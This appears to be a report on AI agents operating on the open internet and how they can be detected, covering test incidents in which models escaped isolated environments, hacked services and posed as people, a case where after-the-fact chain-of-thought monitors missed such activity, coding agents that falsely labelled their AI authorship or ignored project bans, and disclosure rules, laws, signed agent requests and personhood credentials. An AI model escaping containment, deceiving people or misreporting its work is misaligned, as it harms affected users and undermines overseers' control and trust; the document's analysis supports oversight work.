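Anthropic found this incident and two others by searching about 141,000 of its test transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

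Even an organisation that holds the full records can therefore miss an agent on the open internet for months. Automated monitoring of those records can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's chain of thought after the event, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably detected the behaviour.

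OpenAI had a similar failure in July, when models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They also compromised accounts on four other services, according to Thubron. The exchange on myNetwork was new because, as Semafor notes, the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by then involved no obvious attempt to deceive people.

### Whether this happens outside tests

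In August, UK AISI wrote that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". AISI was careful to describe only the evidence it had, but its statement is a weak reason to think such activity is absent.

AISI can read the full records of its own tests, and iTnews reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. Test transcripts cannot show what an agent is doing on a private operator's computer. To look for that, AISI would need records from platforms, model developers or operators, or public traces that identify an agent.

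The incident shows why public traces may not be enough to reveal an AI agent. Without AISI's log, the discussion on myNetwork would have looked like a failed attack by a person with two accounts. Demir had no reason to report an AI, and a search of news stories for rogue agents would not have found the case. Similar attacks outside tests could also be mistaken for human hacking.

There are still reasons to expect less of this behaviour outside tests. AISI used models without the filters that companies normally apply to public products and gave them a task that called for hacking. Anthropic found that the filters on its generally available model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. The company also considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

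Those reasons apply mainly to the attack, not to every part of the deception. An agent that poses as a person and sends a useful correction to Tidetable may not trigger a filter against hacking. How closely outside cases resemble the incident also depends on which part of it one compares. No agent outside a test is known to have combined malicious code with invented reviewers, but MJ Rathbun had already published a personal attack on a maintainer, and the account at Fedora had worn down a maintainer with generated arguments.

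Evidence can also come from outside a developer's own records. In discussing later incidents involving OpenAI's models, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September report by the research lab Transluce, which found early agent activity on the website urlquery.net.

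## Disclosure rules and identity checks

Without disclosure rules or identity checks, observers have to judge from a post or commit whether an AI produced it. Platforms and projects can instead require contributors to say when they use AI, or to prove something a post can't show, such as that a person holds the account. Software projects have written many disclosure rules because maintainers have to spend time on every contribution from a stranger.

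### Why maintainers wrote rules

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular free software project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now receive hundreds at once, and each report can take a volunteer two to eight hours.

Curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, paid people over $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed security flaws from 2019 on (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026, *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*). Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. He said in a talk that the share had once been about one in six (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). He described a convincing report about a function that did not exist, with faked output from a debugging tool. Curl ended the payments in early 2026.

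The quality of the reports then recovered, although AI use did not fall. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that 15–16% of reports are now real vulnerabilities, and that curl receives about twice as many reports as in 2025. He thinks, from their wording, that almost all involve AI. Ending the payments may have put off careless reporters, or the AI tools may have improved, but his figures don't show which. Either way, AI use was no longer a good sign of whether a report was worth reading.

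Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason for rejection. Respondents wanted an explanation, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the code later.

The extra load may be hurting newcomers. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 repositories and found that in 2025, projects merged pull requests from one-time contributors at a rate 18.18% below a forecast based on earlier activity. Because this compares time periods rather than AI and human code, stricter reviewing could explain part of the drop. Mentors also said that a beginner's mistakes used to show them what the beginner had misunderstood, but a polished patch from a model hides this.

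### Four kinds of rule

Most popular GitHub projects have no written rule about AI. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, about one in eight. They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, and 83.3% of the combined 281 permit or encourage AI in code contributions.

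The table shows four kinds of rule, which many projects combine. The vouching example comes from codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*.

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies | Example | Evidence it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI code | 14.9% | Zig, a programming language, accepts no AI-generated code or prose | An admission, if a contributor makes one |
| Required disclosure | 48.8% | Deno, a program for running JavaScript, wants AI use declared in the pull request | A statement, which may be false |
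| Responsible human | 67.3% | rust-analyzer, a tool for Rust programmers, requires a person who understands the work | Answers to a reviewer's questions |
| Vouching | No figure | Ghostty, a terminal program, relies on trusted people to vouch for newcomers | An existing member's judgement |

Vouching is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on what newcomers say about themselves. But the member who vouches may know the newcomer only through text and code, which an agent can produce. Ghostty also keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI work, and other projects can use it.

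Maintainers may want to ban AI-assisted contributions even when nobody has hidden anything. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request that a member of the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system, generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a complete ban. They objected to code from a known colleague, so an identity check would not have satisfied them.

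Some rules reduce the evidence of AI use. Requests, a Python project, allows AI help but tells contributors to remove any line that names an AI as co-author and to take responsibility for all the code. The Linux kernel project no longer asks for model names in commit messages, to avoid advertising companies' products. Other policies are vague about when contributors must disclose AI use. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found policies that use words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which two honest contributors could interpret differently.

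AutoGPT tests for a responsible human by asking contributors to sign a legal agreement, and closes a pull request if the contributor hasn't signed after a week. Signing requires a browser and a GitHub login on a separate site. Tindle told GitHub that agents are bad at this today. They may get better at it, since some agents already operate a browser in which the user is logged in.

### How often contributors comply

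Li and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that disclosed AI use in the first nine months of 2026. The median was 4.56% across eight large scientific Python projects that asked contributors to disclose AI use, and 0.43% across eleven quantum computing projects, only three of which asked. The difference is consistent with the idea that asking increases disclosure, but the two groups differ in other ways too.

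Neither figure is a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the pull requests involved AI. At the median Python project, nearly everyone complied if AI helped with 5% of pull requests, but about one contributor in eleven did if it helped with half. A few people can also account for most disclosures. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

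Stenberg tried a stricter version of the rule by adding a question about AI use to curl's report form. According to Brockmeier, the question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. This suggests that people are less honest when an admission may count against their report. Only 14% of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected disclosed AI use, which supports the same conclusion, although maintainers had chosen those pull requests for being bad.

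*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) directly tested four coding agents on 106 real tasks from 49 repositories with rules about AI. Each agent worked on a private copy and prepared a pull request that nobody submitted. The table gives the range across the four agents.

| What the agent received | Disclosed AI use correctly | Declined to contribute where the project bans AI |
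|---|---|---|
| Only the task and the repository | 17–40% | 0% |
| The rule, quoted in a file of instructions for agents | 20–77% | 0–10% |
| One message afterwards naming the broken rule | 55–97% | 0–23% |

The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs without help. Some disclosures were also false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and in other runs an agent ticked a box stating that no AI was involved.

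Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are far more likely to follow instructions to add something to their work than instructions to withdraw it. Each percentage they report comes from about 30 runs or fewer, the tasks were simple, and newer models may do better. Even so, a project that bans AI can't count on agents to comply with the ban.

AI work can go unlabeled even when nobody means to hide it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project whose members used agents openly. Early on, the agents ran on people's computers and committed under those people's names by default. An agent's name appears on 28.4% of the project's 2,778 commits, though some of the others may be human work.

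A label doesn't prove AI authorship either. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that GitHub does not authenticate lines naming an AI as co-author, so anyone can add one. The study therefore treats these lines as declarations, not verified authorship.

A required disclosure can also fail to settle a dispute. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a case in which a media player's maintainer closed a pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines as they typed. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their votes are not evidence of how the contributor wrote the code. Deno's rule threatens rejection on suspicion of undisclosed AI use, but a maintainer applying it would face the same uncertainty.

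### What GitHub and Reddit require

GitHub's terms of service allow only humans to create accounts. They permit "machine accounts" for automated tasks if a person sets the account up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. One person may have one free machine account alongside a personal one.

Kestrel44 could therefore be an agent's account and still comply with GitHub's terms, if its operator registered it. The terms give GitHub somebody to hold responsible, but Ruth cannot learn from them alone that she is dealing with a machine. An operator who runs ten free accounts breaks the limit, but GitHub could discover this only by linking the accounts.

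Reddit has long allowed bots, and many of its communities use them for routine moderation. In May 2025, soon after the Zurich experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the site would need to know whether its users were human, but not their names. In March 2026 he announced labels for automated accounts and human checks for accounts that behave suspiciously. Options for these checks include passkeys, which a person unlocks on a phone or computer with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

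A passkey check is good evidence that somebody was at the device at that moment, but it does not show who wrote the account's earlier comments or who will write later ones. Reddit also checks only accounts that look automated. Individual communities can set stricter rules than the site does, as r/ChangeMyView did when it banned undisclosed AI comments.

### The law in the European Union and California

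Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not this duty. It also gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

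The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. The main duty therefore falls on the company that makes a forum agent, not on the person who switches it on. People who use AI professionally have a narrower duty to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This second duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, nor does it apply to someone who runs an agent as a private hobby.

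Article 50 has no exemption for free software, so OpenClaw's licence would not exempt it. It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant is "intended" to interact with strangers on a forum when its developer built it to serve its own user. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. No fine under Article 50 seems to have been reported so far, but the duty is only months old.

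California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, applies to people who use bots and places no duty on platforms. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States.

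These conditions exclude most of the accounts in the best-known cases. The gardening forum is too small. GitHub is large enough, but correcting a tide table there is not an attempt to sell something or influence an election. The Zurich comments tried to change opinions, which the law covers only if the aim was to influence a sale or a vote. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", so an operator who approves every post could argue that it does not apply. More than seven years on, there seems to be no reported case of California penalising an operator under the law.

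### Signed requests from agents

Web Bot Auth is a proposal that lets an honest agent prove to a website which service it belongs to. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on it in 2025. Suppose a company's agent wants to read the gardening forum:

1. The company creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
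2. Before each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short record, which includes the forum's address and an expiry time.
3. The software sends the signature with the request, along with the address where the forum can find the public key.
4. The forum fetches the key and checks the signature. If somebody has copied the signature from a request to another site, or if it has expired, the check fails.

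A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the company's private key. The signature is far better evidence than a User-Agent string, which any visitor can copy. It does not identify the customer or show whether a person approved the visit.

No authority has to issue the keys, but the forum must still decide which companies to trust. Many small sites will probably leave that decision to a traffic company such as Cloudflare, whose staff helped write the proposal and whose software accepts these signatures. An unknown developer could then sign every request correctly and still be blocked. The loss of privacy is small if all of a company's customers share a key, but if each customer's agent had its own, websites could use the keys to track individuals from site to site.

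Adoption was at an early stage when Staufer and colleagues compiled their index, in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

### Personhood credentials

People could instead prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this. An issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can use it to trace that person's online activity, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. The proposal relies on the fact that AI cannot yet pass as a human in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

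Suppose Ruth wants a credential. She visits an issuer, which checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, perhaps with an identity document or a biometric scan. Her phone creates a private key and a public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. When the gardening forum requires proof, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that her private key matches some key on the list without revealing which one.

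Ruth's phone also computes a code from her private key and the forum's name. The code is always the same on that forum, so she can't use the credential to open a second account there as a different person. On another site her code is different, and the two sites can't match the codes.

The forum thus learns that one enrolled person is behind the account, without learning her name. A moderator could read a thousand comments carefully and still not know whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one.

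Governments, companies or other organisations could issue such credentials. Adler and colleagues favour a choice of issuers, because a single one could exclude people or abuse its power. However, each person may then be able to obtain a small number of credentials instead of only one. People without documents, a suitable phone or an enrolment office nearby may be unable to get a credential. Even if the mathematics protects people's privacy online, an issuer that scans faces or eyes has to handle sensitive data at enrolment.

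World ID, which scans people's irises with a device called an Orb, is the closest thing to a large deployment of personhood credentials. It has enrolled more than ten million people, a small share of those online. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting iris data there. No major social platform seems to require a personhood credential from all its users.

### What a missing label is worth

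Critics object that only honest operators will follow disclosure rules and label their AI accounts. Nesbitt (2026) makes this argument in a parody of an internet standard, which forbids AI contributors to claim to be human, among many other rules. Nesbitt notes that operators willing to disclose would mostly have behaved well anyway, so the standard restricts only contributors who did not need restricting.

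Supporters can reply that when honest users label their work, a missing label becomes informative. Maintainers of the JavaScript tool webpack apply a version of this idea. They may doubt that a person has reviewed a submission if it seems to rely heavily on AI and does not disclose it.

A missing label is stronger evidence that a contribution came from a person when more AI contributions are labelled. Suppose Ruth receives 1,000 pull requests, 50 of them from agents, and people never label their own work as AI. If agents disclose AI use in 95% of their pull requests, two or three unlabelled ones remain among about 950 from people, so an unlabelled pull request has roughly a 0.3% chance of coming from an agent. If they disclose it in 40%, the best unaided rate in the test of coding agents, 30 remain and the chance is 3.1%. Ruth learns little from the missing label in that case, since the chance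 was 5% before she checked.

High compliance with the disclosure rule reassures Ruth about unlabelled work in general, but it does not help her find the two or three undisclosed agents that remain. If a log or a confession later shows that kestrel44 was an agent, though, Ruth can remove the account for breaking the rule without proving that its code did harm.

The lack of a personhood credential is useful evidence that an account is run by an AI agent only if nearly all people have one. Suppose a forum has 20,000 accounts, 100 of them run by AI agents, and 98 of the agents lack a credential. If 95% of the human members have one, 995 people lack it too, and an account without a credential has about a 9% chance of being an agent's. If only 10% of the human members have one, the chance is about 0.5%, roughly the same as the share of agents in the whole forum. In both cases, expelling everyone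 without a credential would remove far more people than agents.

A credential also doesn't prevent its holder from handing the account to an agent. Ruth could prove on Monday that she is a person, then let software write all her comments from Tuesday. The limit of one account per person would still matter, because an operator who wanted a hundred accounts would have to recruit, pay or deceive about a hundred people. The forum could also require a fresh proof with each comment, but this would try users' patience and would show only that somebody had approved the comment, not that they had read it.
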